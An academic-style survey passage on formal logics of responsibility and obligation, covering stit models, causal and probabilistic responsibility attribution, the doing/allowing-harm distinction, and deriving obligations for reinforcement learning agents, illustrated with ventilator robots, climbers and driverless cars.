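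Their models give each action a name that includes its agent, such as "Alice shoots". They also include a relation between actions, in which one action opposes another if the first generally interferes with the second. For example, hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting. No action opposes itself, and an action that opposes one person's action also opposes any joint action that includes the opposed action.

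An outcome is an expected result of an action if it comes about on every history on which the agent performs the action and nobody performs an action that opposes it. An agent or group is then:

- **potentially responsible** for an outcome if it comes about, was not settled, and is an expected result of what they did,
- **strongly responsible** if their action also passes the but-for test and they had an alternative, and
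- **plainly responsible** if their action also passes the NESS test and they had an alternative.

The strict but-for test used here requires that, with everyone else's actions held fixed, every alternative open to the agent guarantees that the outcome does not occur.

Alice is responsible for Dan's death in all three senses. Beth's standing still also passes the but-for and NESS tests, since Dan would have lived if she had hit Alice's arm. The only reason Beth is not responsible is that Dan's death was not an expected result of her standing still. He would still have lived if Beth had stood there and Alice had not fired.

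The definitions also give verdicts on the case in which Alice and Carl each fire a fatal shot:

| | Expected to kill Dan | But-for | NESS | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shot | yes | no | yes | potential and plain |
| Carl's shot | yes | no | yes | potential and plain |
| Both shots as a joint action | yes | no | no | potential only |

The joint action fails the NESS test because a sufficient set must not contain a smaller sufficient set, and either shot is sufficient alone. Canavotto takes this to mean that no responsibility is left over for the pair once each shooter is responsible. The reverse happens if Alice and Carl push Dan off a cliff and neither push would have been enough alone. The pair is then strongly responsible, but neither is individually responsible in any of the three senses, because neither push was expected to kill him.

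In the case closest to preemption, Alice's bullet kills Dan, while Carl's hits Diana, who has run between Carl and Dan. Carl is only potentially responsible for Dan's death, which fits a charge of attempted murder. But the definitions cover only simultaneous actions that take one step, so they do not apply to Baxter, who waits to see what Sassan does. Canavotto leaves sequences of actions to future work.

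These additions do not distinguish the two ventilator cases. The robot is the only agent, so nobody can oppose its actions. If the robot can only press the switch or wait, the patient's death is an expected result of pressing it in one case and of waiting in the other. Both actions also pass the but-for and NESS tests, so the robot is strongly responsible in both cases. Beth is not responsible because the threat to Dan comes from another agent, who might have acted differently. If a fault or a flood had threatened him instead, standing still would have made her strongly responsible.

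A modeller could treat the ventilator's fault as a move by an extra agent, "nature", at the same moment as the robot's choice. Waiting would then not be expected to kill the patient, since the fault might not occur. But in the original story the ventilator has already stopped when the robot chooses, so this model changes the order of events to get the desired verdict.

Listing the robot's movements in more detail doesn't solve the problem either, because the verdict then depends on how finely the modeller divides them, as it did in Bennett's account. Suppose the robot again has 100 possible movements, one of which presses the switch. Keeping still when the ventilator has stopped now fails the but-for test, because 98 of the 99 alternatives would not have saved the patient. Pressing the switch when the ventilator is running still passes, so the robot is strongly responsible only for switching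 the ventilator off. But if the modeller distinguishes two ways of pressing the switch, neither passes, because the patient would also have died if the robot had pressed it the other way.

The definitions also give weak results when chance is involved, as Streit objects. The assassin whose shot might have missed is not even potentially responsible for the politician's death, because on one history the shot misses even though nobody opposes it.

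### Causes in a sequence of moves

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, AAAI 2026) defines causes in many-step games like those of ATL. The modeller writes effect laws, which specify what changes after any combination of moves. One move, "wait", is always available and has no effects.

The procedure for finding causes starts from a record of the moves and an outcome that was false at the beginning and true at the end. It then works backwards:

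1. Find the step at which the outcome became true and after which it stayed true.
2. Replace as many moves in that step as possible with "wait", keeping all later steps as they were, so that the outcome still comes about. The remaining moves are a direct cause. There may be several such minimal sets of moves.
3. Find the earlier step that made it possible for these moves to happen and to produce the outcome. Treat this condition as a new outcome and repeat the procedure.

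The result is one or more causal chains. A group is **causally responsible** for the outcome if at least one complete chain includes a non-waiting move by every member.

Suppose one prison guard loads a gun and another uses it to shoot an inmate. The shooting directly causes the death, and the loading enabled the shooting to kill, so both guards are causally responsible. A doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death is not causally responsible, because this account does not count doing nothing as an actual cause. The doctor may still have passive strategic responsibility, which is passive responsibility applied to whole strategies instead of single choices.

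Karimian and colleagues test the procedure on a bottle that breaks after one throw from Billy or two from Suzy. In the first scenario, Suzy has already thrown once, and then both throw at the same time. The procedure finds two complete chains, one made up of Suzy's moves and the other of Billy's. In the second scenario, Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle and Billy throws a step later. Billy's throw is not in any chain, because the bottle was already broken. They also prove, for over-determination in general, that if two chains differ only in their earliest step, neither chain's moves in that step can be a proper subset of the other's.

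Sassan's case works the same way as Billy's late throw. If we replace Sassan's shot with "wait" and leave the other moves as they were, Victor lives, so the shot is a cause. Baxter's plan makes no difference because the procedure uses the moves Baxter actually made, and he never fired. Sassan is causally responsible even if he could not have stopped Baxter and so could not have saved Victor.

Another of their examples shows how causal and strategic responsibility differ. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, one of the killers would have done so a step later. A guard could have intervened but did not.

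| | Causally responsible | Passively responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | yes | yes |
| Waiter | yes | no |
| Guard | no | yes |

The cases of the waiter and the guard prove that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Karimian and colleagues also define combined responsibility, which requires both kinds. The two killers have it, but the waiter and the guard do not.

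This account finally separates the ventilator cases. When the robot switches the ventilator off, replacing that move with "wait" would have kept the patient alive, so the robot is causally responsible. When it fails to restart the ventilator, none of its moves belongs to a chain, so it is only passively responsible. One might therefore equate doing harm with causal responsibility, and allowing harm with passive responsibility that is not also causal.

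The verdicts match common opinion in several cases that caused trouble for Bennett. For example, if Henry waves an arm and sets off the motion detector, he is causally responsible for Bill's death, but if he keeps still while the dust settles, he is only passively responsible.

In other cases the match fails. The donor who phones an attorney to cancel a payment makes a move that leads to the child's death, so he is causally responsible, although Bennett meant the example as one of letting die. The agent who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest and keeps still makes no move, so he is not causally responsible, although many people would call this killing. Causal responsibility is also broader than doing harm in the ordinary sense. The guard who loaded the gun contributed to the inmate's death, but most people would say that the other guard killed him. Any move that removes a protection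 can belong to a chain, so the account gives the same verdict as Quinn, not Foot, on switching off the ventilator.

Karimian and colleagues consider only causes that bring about something new, not causes that keep something going. If a robot takes over from another in holding a door shut, the door was already shut at the start, so the procedure finds no cause of its staying shut. They also leave out what the agents know and intend. A waiter who did not know that the drink was poisoned is just as causally responsible as one who poisoned it.

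### Shares of responsibility

The effect laws fix the result of each combination of moves, so the modeller can include chance only by adding it as another player. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses games with probabilities and divides responsibility into shares.

In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction from different directions. They crash if neither stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash.

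For each group of agents, Mu and Najib calculate how likely the crash would have been if the group had acted as it did and everyone else had done their best to prevent it:

| Who acts as they did | Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both | neither | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 | 0.2 |
| neither | both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The cars could not have reduced the risk below 0.12, so the amount of responsibility to divide is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Mu and Najib divide it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. We start with every agent trying to prevent the crash, then switch the agents to their actual behaviour one at a time and record how much each switch raises the risk. An agent's share is the average increase from its switch over all possible orders.

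- Car 1 raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if it switches first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it switches second. Its share is (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64.
- Car 2 raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.2 if it switches first, and from 0.6 to 1 if it switches second. Its share is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24.

Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares always add up to the full amount, agents who make the same difference get equal shares, and an agent who makes no difference gets nothing. Mu and Najib also add these shares to a probabilistic version of ATL, so a designer can check whether an agent's share stays below a given limit.

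The measure handles over-determination reasonably well. If Alice and Carl each fire a fatal shot, the first to switch raises the risk of death from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a share of ½. But the same calculation gives Sassan and Baxter ½ each if Sassan could not have stopped Baxter, even though Baxter never fires, because Baxter's strategy of shooting if Sassan hesitates would also have been enough to kill Victor.

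Omissions are also a problem. Suppose hitting Alice's arm would certainly have saved Dan. If only Alice switches to her actual behaviour, Beth hits her arm, and if only Beth switches, Alice does not fire, so Dan lives in both cases. He dies only once both have switched, so Alice, who shot him, and Beth, who was petrified and did nothing, each have a share of ½.

This happens because the measure is counterfactual. It depends on how much an agent's behaviour raised the probability of the outcome, whether that behaviour was an act or an omission. The cars' failure to brake was an omission, but the shares would still be 0.64 and 0.24 if the cars braked by default and each had overridden its brakes. For the same reason, the robot has a share of 1 in both ventilator cases.

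### What the modeller has to supply

Of these accounts, only the one that uses effect laws distinguishes the two ventilator cases regardless of how finely the modeller divides the robot's movements. But it requires the modeller to write a law for everything that can change and to decide what counts as waiting. The account with opposing actions requires less, but someone still has to name the actions and list which ones oppose which. The expected results depend on that list, so the verdict on Beth does too. Canavotto accepts that people may disagree about the list and considers this an advantage, because it separates telling a causal story from justifying it.

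Effect laws are at least better than writing "the robot does harm" into the model, because one law about the ventilator covers every case that involves it, and an engineer can test the law on the machine.

The decision about what counts as waiting is harder to test, because models that make it differently can fit the same log of events. Suppose the ventilator runs only while the robot sends it a signal every second. The robot stops sending signals and the patient dies. If the modeller treats each signal as a separate move, the robot was waiting when it stopped, and is not causally responsible for the death. If the modeller instead assumes that the signals continue automatically until the robot makes the move "suspend", the robot is causally responsible.

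## Whether an obligation can forbid doing harm without requiring its prevention

Causal responsibility can distinguish the two ventilator cases after the event. A hospital also needs rules for its robot beforehand, and it may want to forbid the robot from killing patients without requiring it to rescue every patient it can. Stit formulas seem to offer a simple way to do this, because "not" can go in two different places.

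### Two places for "not"

Suppose a climber is hanging from a rope and agent α has three choices. α can cut the rope, and the climber dies. α can leave the climber to try to climb up alone, which may or may not work. Or α can haul the climber up, and the climber lives. There are two duties α might have:

- **Negative duty:** α ought not to see to it that the climber dies, written ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: the climber dies]].
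- **Positive duty:** α ought to see to it that the climber lives, written ⊙[α cstit: the climber lives].

| Choice | Histories | Negative duty | Positive duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the rope | c₁ (dies) | breached | breached |
| Leave the climber | c₂ (dies), c₃ (lives) | met | breached |
| Haul the climber up | c₄ (lives) | met | met |

On c₃ the climber survives, but α has still breached the positive duty, because leaving the climber did not guarantee survival. (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define ⊙ with cstit only, because this makes the logic simpler. The dstit inside the negative duty is still useful, since with cstit there everyone at a deathbed would be seeing to a settled death.)

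Which of these duties α has depends on how the histories are valued. If only the climber's survival matters, hauling strongly dominates the other two choices, and α has both duties. Suppose instead that α would lose some fingers to frostbite by hauling, and that the climber's survival has value 10 without this injury and 7 with it, while the climber's death has value 0. Then hauling (7) and leaving (0 or 10) are both optimal, but cutting the rope (0) is not, so α has the negative duty without the positive one.

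So ⊙ can forbid guaranteeing a death without requiring anyone to prevent one. But it does this in the same way it made the first $5 gamble optional. The odds again make no difference, so α may save its fingers even if the climber has one chance in a million of getting up alone.

The negative duty also forbids too little. If the middle choice is instead to saw halfway through the rope, which may or may not hold afterwards, the histories and values can stay the same, so the duty permits α to saw. Most people would call sawing the rope attempted murder, or murder if it breaks.

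In other cases it forbids too much. Suppose the climber is too weak to climb, so α can only haul, in which case the climber certainly lives, or leave, in which case the climber certainly dies. Each choice guarantees either death or survival, so if α's choice does not guarantee death, it guarantees survival. This means "α does not see to it that the climber dies" and "α sees to it that the climber lives" are true on the same histories, and an operator that depends only on histories cannot require the first without requiring the second. The same holds for any number of choices, as long as each has a certain result. A ban on seeing to deaths therefore also requires the ventilator robot to restart every stopped ventilator it can.

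The two positions of "not" give a negative and a positive duty. But the distinction between them depends on whether a choice makes death certain, and an agent can kill or let die in either case.

### Killing one person to stop five killings

A second problem is that the values usually depend on what happens and not on who does it. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* describes a case in which the Mafia will murder five innocent people if an agent α does nothing. The agent can reliably prevent this, but only by killing a sixth person. Let f₁ be the history on which α kills the sixth person and the five live, and f₂ the history on which α does not kill and the five die. If the value of a history is minus the number of deaths, f₁ is worth −1 and f₂ is worth −5. The choice {f₁} strongly dominates {f₂}, so α ought to see to it that the sixth person dies. If the Mafia might still relent,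 not killing leads to a value of −5 or 0, so neither choice dominates and α may do either. Many people think α must not kill in either version.

We could let killings count for more than other deaths, say −10 each instead of −1. Then α ought not to kill one person to prevent five accidental deaths, since −10 is worse than −5. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, points out that this does not help when there are killings on both sides. α's killing counts for −10 and the Mafia's five count for −50, so α still ought to kill the one.

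Nor can we treat α's killings alone as especially bad, if the same prohibition applies to everybody. In Schroeder's example, Franz, Hans and Jens can each commit a murder that would prevent the other two from committing one each. A single ranking that forbade all of these murders would have to satisfy the following, where ">" means "is better than":

only Jens kills > Jens and Franz kill > only Hans kills > Hans and Franz kill > only Jens kills

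The first and third steps hold because fewer killings are better. The second holds because Hans must not kill to stop the other two, and the fourth because Jens must not do so either. Together, the steps would make an outcome better than itself, so no assignment of one value to each history can satisfy all four.

### Giving each agent its own values

Bartha proposes letting the value of a history vary from agent to agent, which removes the contradiction. If, in α's values, each killing by α counts −10 and every other death −1, then killing the sixth person is worth −10 and not killing is worth −5, so α ought not to kill. In somebody else's values, α's killing may count only −1, which is consistent because the numbers belong to different rankings. The definition of ⊙ needs no other change. The prohibition has a threshold, since α ought to kill one person to stop eleven killings, but a larger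 weight on α's own killings raises that threshold as far as we like.

Philosophers call this method "consequentializing". Consequentialism is the view that an agent ought always to bring about the best outcome. To consequentialize another moral view is to rewrite it as a special ranking of outcomes.

The weights help only if the model identifies which deaths are killings by α, and the stit operators cannot do this. The Mafia are certain to kill unless α stops them, so α guarantees five deaths that were not already settled by not killing. If we count every death that α sees to, not killing is worth −50 and killing is worth −10, and α ought to kill after all. The modeller has to identify killings in some other way, for instance with a causal relation.

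Timing creates a further problem. In Redemption Footbridge, a case from Muñoz's *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2020), you have already sent a trolley towards five people, intending to murder them. You can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him reduces the number of people you murder from five to one, so it is better by your own values, yet it still seems wrong. The values must therefore depend on the moment as well as the agent, with less weight given to killings already under way.

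A killing already under way must have a higher weight than other deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Hanna's in which an agent has put poison in a teapot and can either warn the one person who will drink from it or save five others from drowning. Intuitively, the agent must give the warning. But the agent must not drive over an unconscious person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. We can fit both judgments by giving a present killing a weight of 40, a killing under way 6 and any other death 1. Warning the victim then allows deaths with a total weight of 5, while failing to warn allows a death with a weight of 6. Driving over the person causes a death with a weight of 40 to prevent deaths with a total weight of 30. But we chose these weights to fit the judgments, so the weights do not explain the judgments.

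Schroeder mainly objects to this lack of explanation. Consequentialism is attractive because it seems strange to forbid an act that makes things go best. Under the new theory, Franz should bring about what is "good-relative-to" Franz, and the theory keeps this attraction only if we already understand that phrase. Otherwise we could replace it with "orange-relative-to" and lose nothing. "Good-relative-to Franz" cannot mean "good for Franz", since Franz's duties may require him to make sacrifices. *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints* makes a related point about a man, Brown, who could kill one bystander to stop somebody else killing two. If a killing by Brown is especially bad from his point of view, that may explain his squeamishness, but not why the killing is impermissible.

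Muñoz argues that consequentializers undercut their own reason for being consequentialists. The idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes, in which case acts with the same effects cannot differ in value. Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish at will. In one case, the villain makes one person vanish because that is the only way to save five others. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and the villain saves the five instead of the one. The effects are the same, but the villain kills only in the first case. As with the ventilator pair, a modeller can assign different values to the two cases, but nothing in the trees explains the difference.

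These objections are less serious for a modeller who only wants the right verdicts, because the numbers in a stit model don't have to measure goodness. But then the numbers only encode a prohibition that the modeller already accepted on other grounds. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, tries to supply those grounds by combining agent-relative values with Kant's theory of the value of persons. Respect for persons then explains the prohibition, and the ranking only represents it.

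*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* keeps a single ranking but applies it to first-person outcomes. Hans can think of the outcome "I kill" in a way that nobody else quite can, and the ranking places every agent's "I kill" outcome at the bottom. The histories in a tree are not first-personal, so a modeller would have to assign values to history-agent pairs. This has the same effect on ⊙ as giving each agent its own values.

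### Stipulating the ideal histories

With O_α, the modeller needs no values. If f₂ is α's only ideal history, α ought not to see to it that the sixth person dies. Franz, Hans and Jens can also have different ideal histories without contradiction.

O_α can treat the two ventilator cases differently even though they have the same tree, with the patient dying on e₁ and living on e₂. The modeller specifies the ideal histories separately from the tree, and can make e₂ the only ideal history when the ventilator is running and both histories ideal when it has stopped. The robot then has a duty not to switch off a running ventilator but no duty to restart a stopped one.

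This states the constraint exactly but does not explain it. A modeller could swap the two sets, so that the robot had to restart stopped ventilators but was free to switch off running ones, and every condition that van Berkel and Lyon place on ideal histories would still hold. The modeller can use the logic to check that the obligations are consistent and within the robot's power, but must already know which of the two cases is a killing.

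An unwelcome by-product is that O_α(the five die) is also true, since the five people die on α's only ideal history. With agent-relative values, ⊙[α cstit: the five die] is likewise true, because α's only optimal choice guarantees the five deaths. Neither operator separates what α has to do from what else happens when α does it. The formula is less alarming than it looks, since it would be false if α also had a way of saving all six. Still, an engineer who gave it to a machine as an instruction would be ordering the machine to see to five deaths.

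### Forbidding actions or causes

The by-product disappears if the prohibition applies directly to what α does. Portmore calls this the side-constraint approach, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1974. It restricts the types of act an agent may perform, whatever the agent hopes to achieve by them. For example, we could forbid every move that would make α causally responsible for a death, in the sense of Karimian and colleagues. α would break this rule by killing the sixth person, but not by waiting while the Mafia kill the five. The rule only excludes moves, so it creates no duty that the five die.

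AI companies have written prohibitions of this form. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, lists "hard constraints" on Claude's own actions. One of them forbids Claude ever to assist in an attack with biological weapons but does not direct it to prevent such attacks. Anthropic admits that this approach has unattractive results, since Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent somebody else's much more dangerous attack, but it accepts these results for the sake of predictability. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

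Anthropic also points out that Claude can always comply with all the hard constraints at once by refusing. This depends on the constraints restricting actions. If they forbade Claude to see to it, in the stit sense, that an attack happens, refusing would be a breach whenever acting would certainly stop the attack and nobody else could stop it.

The main difficulty is deciding which actions to forbid. A ban on pressing the switch fails because pressing it kills one patient and saves another. A ban on killing is too broad, because most people accept killing in self-defence, and it also assumes that we can already tell killing from letting die. Portmore thinks an absolute ban is plausible only if it is very specific. For example, it might forbid killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will unless doing so produces at least 1,000 units of good.

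Such a ban can also cover risk, which the negative stit duty could not. In Portmore's example, spinning a wheel would certainly save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. If killing someone for certain is permissible only when it saves at least 1,000 lives, a 50% chance of killing someone is permissible only when it saves at least 500, so the ban forbids the spin.

A ban based on causes doesn't need a list of actions, but it forbids far too much. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that nearly everything we do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so an agent who must avoid doing harm should be as passive as possible. In the causal model, α could be sure of obeying only by waiting forever. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour increases somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand.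 Anthropic similarly limits its constraints to cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is doing something of the forbidden kind. A modeller who follows Unruh or Anthropic needs to represent the agent's information as well as the causes, and Karimian and colleagues' definition leaves out that information.

### Whether the logic should draw the distinction

Each of these remedies is worth its drawbacks only if the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. If Rachels is right that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, treating the ventilator cases alike is not a flaw in an operator.

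Rachels's argument compares Smith, who drowns his cousin in the bath, with Jones, who lets his cousin drown in the bath. Scott Hill objects that the two men also had different options, since Jones could have killed his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith could not have merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges him worse than Smith or Jones. A stit model can represent this difference in options, even though a record of events cannot. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing either man would bring his cousin back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

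Shelly Kagan rejects the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, but does not accept Rachels's argument against it. One pair of equally bad acts would show that the distinction never matters only if each morally relevant factor added a fixed amount to the total, and a factor might matter in some settings and not in others. Kagan, like Bennett, objects that no account of the distinction both matches our intuitions and picks out something morally important. Bennett's own account, for example, depends on how many of the agent's other possible movements would also have led to a death, which seems irrelevant to the morality of that death. Bennett suggests that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone, and concludes that there is no moral difference when both are equally easy.

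Defenders of the distinction mostly appeal to rights. Foot holds that people have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and that it usually takes more to justify violating the negative ones. To explain why, Quinn argues that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community and not to you. Howard-Snyder objects that this argument doesn't favour negative rights in particular, since we could equally well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

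Fiona Woollard connects the distinction between doing and allowing harm to ownership. An agent does harm if a chain of suitable facts leads from the agent's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. This makes the harm an imposition on the victim. A requirement to prevent harm is an imposition on the agent, who must use their own body or belongings for somebody else's sake. Woollard concludes that nothing would really belong to us without both constraints against doing harm and permission to allow it.

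People's reactions to runaway trolleys do not settle the dispute. Many think that a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, even though this kills the one. Derek Parfit took such cases to show that it makes no difference whom a threat was already heading towards. Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley or not, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave it alone.

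If Woollard is right, a stit model needs to represent what belongs to whom as well as causes, because the verdict depends on both. Whether a robot kills a patient by removing a ventilator could depend on whose ventilator it is. The reason for the constraint also matters when the agent is a machine. Kamm notes that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons based on the victim apply to both. Reasons based on the agent's point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences, which would make it harder to justify giving a robot values that count its own killings as especially bad.

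## Computing the obligations of a reinforcement learning agent

A robot's designers rarely assign a value to each history. If they train the robot by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward, a number the robot receives on entering each state, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), a stit logic that derives the values of histories from such a reward, and obligations from those values. The name refers only to the calculation with utilities, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that the logic doesn't commit anyone to a theory of ethics.

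EAU grew out of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work on driverless cars. In 2020 they used Horty's dominance logic to formalise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of traffic rules from Intel's Mobileye division. They write the rule against hitting anyone from behind as a duty to refrain, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: α hits someone from behind]], so the car meets it automatically once a collision is settled.

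They also derive an awkward consequence of the rules, which make a car responsible only for collisions that involve itself. A car may therefore refrain from refraining from facilitating a crash between two others. Refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the rules allow the car to see to it that the others crash. This covers only behaviour that guarantees the crash, not repeated braking that might cause a pile-up. The models in the 2020 paper contain no probabilities, which reinforcement learning needs.

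### Rewards, policies and probabilities

The standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states, each labelled with the basic statements that are true there,
- for each state, the actions available to the agent,
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and
- the reward R(s) for entering each state.

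A policy selects one action for every state. Once we fix a policy, the agent has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The value of a policy from a state is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

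EAU describes outcomes in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to the temporal operators X, U, F and G. For example, P≥0.9(F answered) is true at a state of a Markov chain if the probability that somebody eventually answers the alarm, starting from that state, is at least 0.9. Makarova and Abbas (2025) admit in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components.

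With PCTL, a stit statement can be true when an agent's choice guarantees only a probability of an outcome. An assassin whose shot may miss does not see to it that the politician dies. But if the shot kills 70% of the time, [assassin cstit: P≥0.7(F dead)] is true, because choosing to shoot guarantees a 70% chance of death.

In an MDP without a fixed policy, the probability of an outcome depends on what the agent does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 paper therefore quantifies over policies. P≥0.9(F answered) is true if F answered has probability at least 0.9 under every policy, and P≤0.9(F answered) is true if no policy makes that probability higher than 0.9.

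### From states to moments

To evaluate stit formulas, we have to turn the MDP into a tree:

1. The initial state becomes the first moment.
2. Every visit to a state becomes a separate moment, where the same basic statements are true as in the state.
3. The actions available in the state become the agent's choices at that moment. Each choice contains the histories that continue with that action.
4. T(s, a, s′) becomes the probability of reaching the corresponding next moment.
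5. The value of a history is its discounted reward, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The second step needs some care because the 2022 paper identifies a moment with a state and a time. Two routes can lead to the same state at the same time, but a moment has only one past, so a moment must correspond to the whole sequence of states and actions up to that point. This also satisfies the condition of no choice between undivided histories, since histories that begin with different actions separate immediately.

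Independence holds trivially because there is only one agent. Makarova and Abbas treat everyone else as part of the environment, so the victim of an attack would have to treat the bystander's decision to help as a chance event. They note that stit models with action types fit MDPs better than basic stit models do. "Press the left button" is one action in the MDP but a different set of histories at each moment in the stit model, and giving those sets a shared type marks them as the same action.

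The next task is to rank the choices. We cannot simply average the values of the histories in a choice, because the average depends on what the agent will choose later, and the MDP contains no probabilities for that. EAU assumes that the agent will always make the best choice from then on. The quality of a choice K at m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × (R(m′) + γ × max Q(K′))

The sum is over the moments m′ that can follow K, and the maximum is over the agent's choices K′ at m′. This is the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to define optimal actions, so the best choices in the tree are exactly the optimal actions in the MDP. Rewards received before m don't affect the ranking, because all histories through m share them.

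The definition of ⊙ stays the same, except that it ranks choices by expected value instead of dominance. In the first $5 gamble, the agent now ought to bet if its chance of winning $10 is above one half.

The care robot also regains the duty it lost when we added a small chance that the patient dies anyway. Suppose going to the bedside leads to full recovery (worth 10) with probability 0.5, lasting damage (6) with probability 0.45 and death (0) with probability 0.05, while paging the nurse leads to lasting damage or death with equal probability. Going has an expected value of 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 and paging has an expected value of 3, so the robot ought to go, and it ought to see to it that the patient lives with probability at least 0.95.

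### Five histories and two kinds of ought

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the calculation with a tree of five histories. At m the agent chooses between K₁ and K₂. K₁ leads to a second moment, m′, where the agent chooses between K₃ and K₄. The values already include the rewards, so no discounting is needed.

| Choice at m | Choice at m′ | History | Probability | Value | True on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
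| K₁ | K₃ | h₁ | 1 | 7 | A |
| K₁ | K₄ | h₂ | 0.7 | 8 | B |
| K₁ | K₄ | h₃ | 0.3 | 4 | B |
| K₂ | none | h₄ | 0.5 | 10 | B |
| K₂ | none | h₅ | 0.5 | 5 | B |

We work backwards from the last choice. K₃ is worth 7 and K₄ is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so the agent would choose K₃ at m′, which makes K₁ worth 7. K₂ is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. K₂ is therefore the only best choice at m, and since B is true on both of its histories, the agent ought to see to it that B. Under dominance, the agent would have no such duty, because K₁ can lead to 4, 7 or 8 and K₂ to 5 or 10, so neither dominates the other.

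The example also shows that the 2022 paper misstates the law it reads as "ought implies can". The paper writes it as ⊙[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A], which means that agents always do what they ought to do, an inference that a deontic logic is supposed to block. At m/h₁ the agent ought to see to it that B but chooses K₁, which does not guarantee B. The paper proves only that some choice guarantees A, so the law should be ⊙[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A].

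Now let the value of h₁ be 10 instead of 7. K₃ is then worth 10, so K₁ is also worth 10 and becomes the single best choice at m. By the definition above, the agent ought to see only to what is true on all of h₁, h₂ and h₃. A is false on h₂ and h₃, so the agent has no duty at m to see to it that A. Yet K₁ is the best choice only because the agent can follow it with K₃, which guarantees A.

Under Horty's strategic ought, by contrast, the agent ought to see to it that A, because the best strategy, K₁ followed by K₃, leaves only h₁ open.

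| Value of h₁ | Best choice at m | Duty at m, judged by the choice | Duty at m, judged by the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | K₂ | B | B |
| 10 | K₁ | neither A nor B | A |

Professor Procrastinate is in the same position as the agent in the second row. Because EAU assumes that he will make the best choice later, accepting the invitation has quality 10, against 5 for declining, so he ought to accept. But judged by today's choice alone, he has no duty to accept and write, even though the possibilist's advice to accept is good only if he writes.

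The 2022 paper judges obligations by the choice and leaves those that belong to a particular policy to future work. According to Makarova and Abbas, the 2024 version of EAU uses a probabilistic form of the strategic stit. They evaluate a PCTL formula in the Markov chain produced by the optimal policy, so the agent's later choices are no longer left open.

### Checking and discovering obligations

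In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker for EAU. It first finds the optimal actions in the initial state by value iteration, which updates an estimate of each state's value until the estimates converge. For each optimal action, it then builds a model in which the agent must begin with that action, and passes the model to PRISM, an existing checker for PCTL. If the formula is true in all of these models, the agent has the obligation.

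This works only if the designer knows what to ask. A designer might check that a nurse robot ought to help a patient eventually, but not think to check whether it also ought to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4. Listing all the obligations isn't practical, because there can be more than 100,000 even among fairly short formulas, and most are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns from a designer's ratings which obligations the designer finds interesting, then searches for more.

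One test used a small grid with a start, a goal and a cliff. The agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and slips in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Four computer science graduate students each rated ten random obligations on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated the tool's suggestions for 20 rounds, and finally rated a mixture of ten optimised and ten random obligations. The optimised obligations averaged 66 and the random ones 13.

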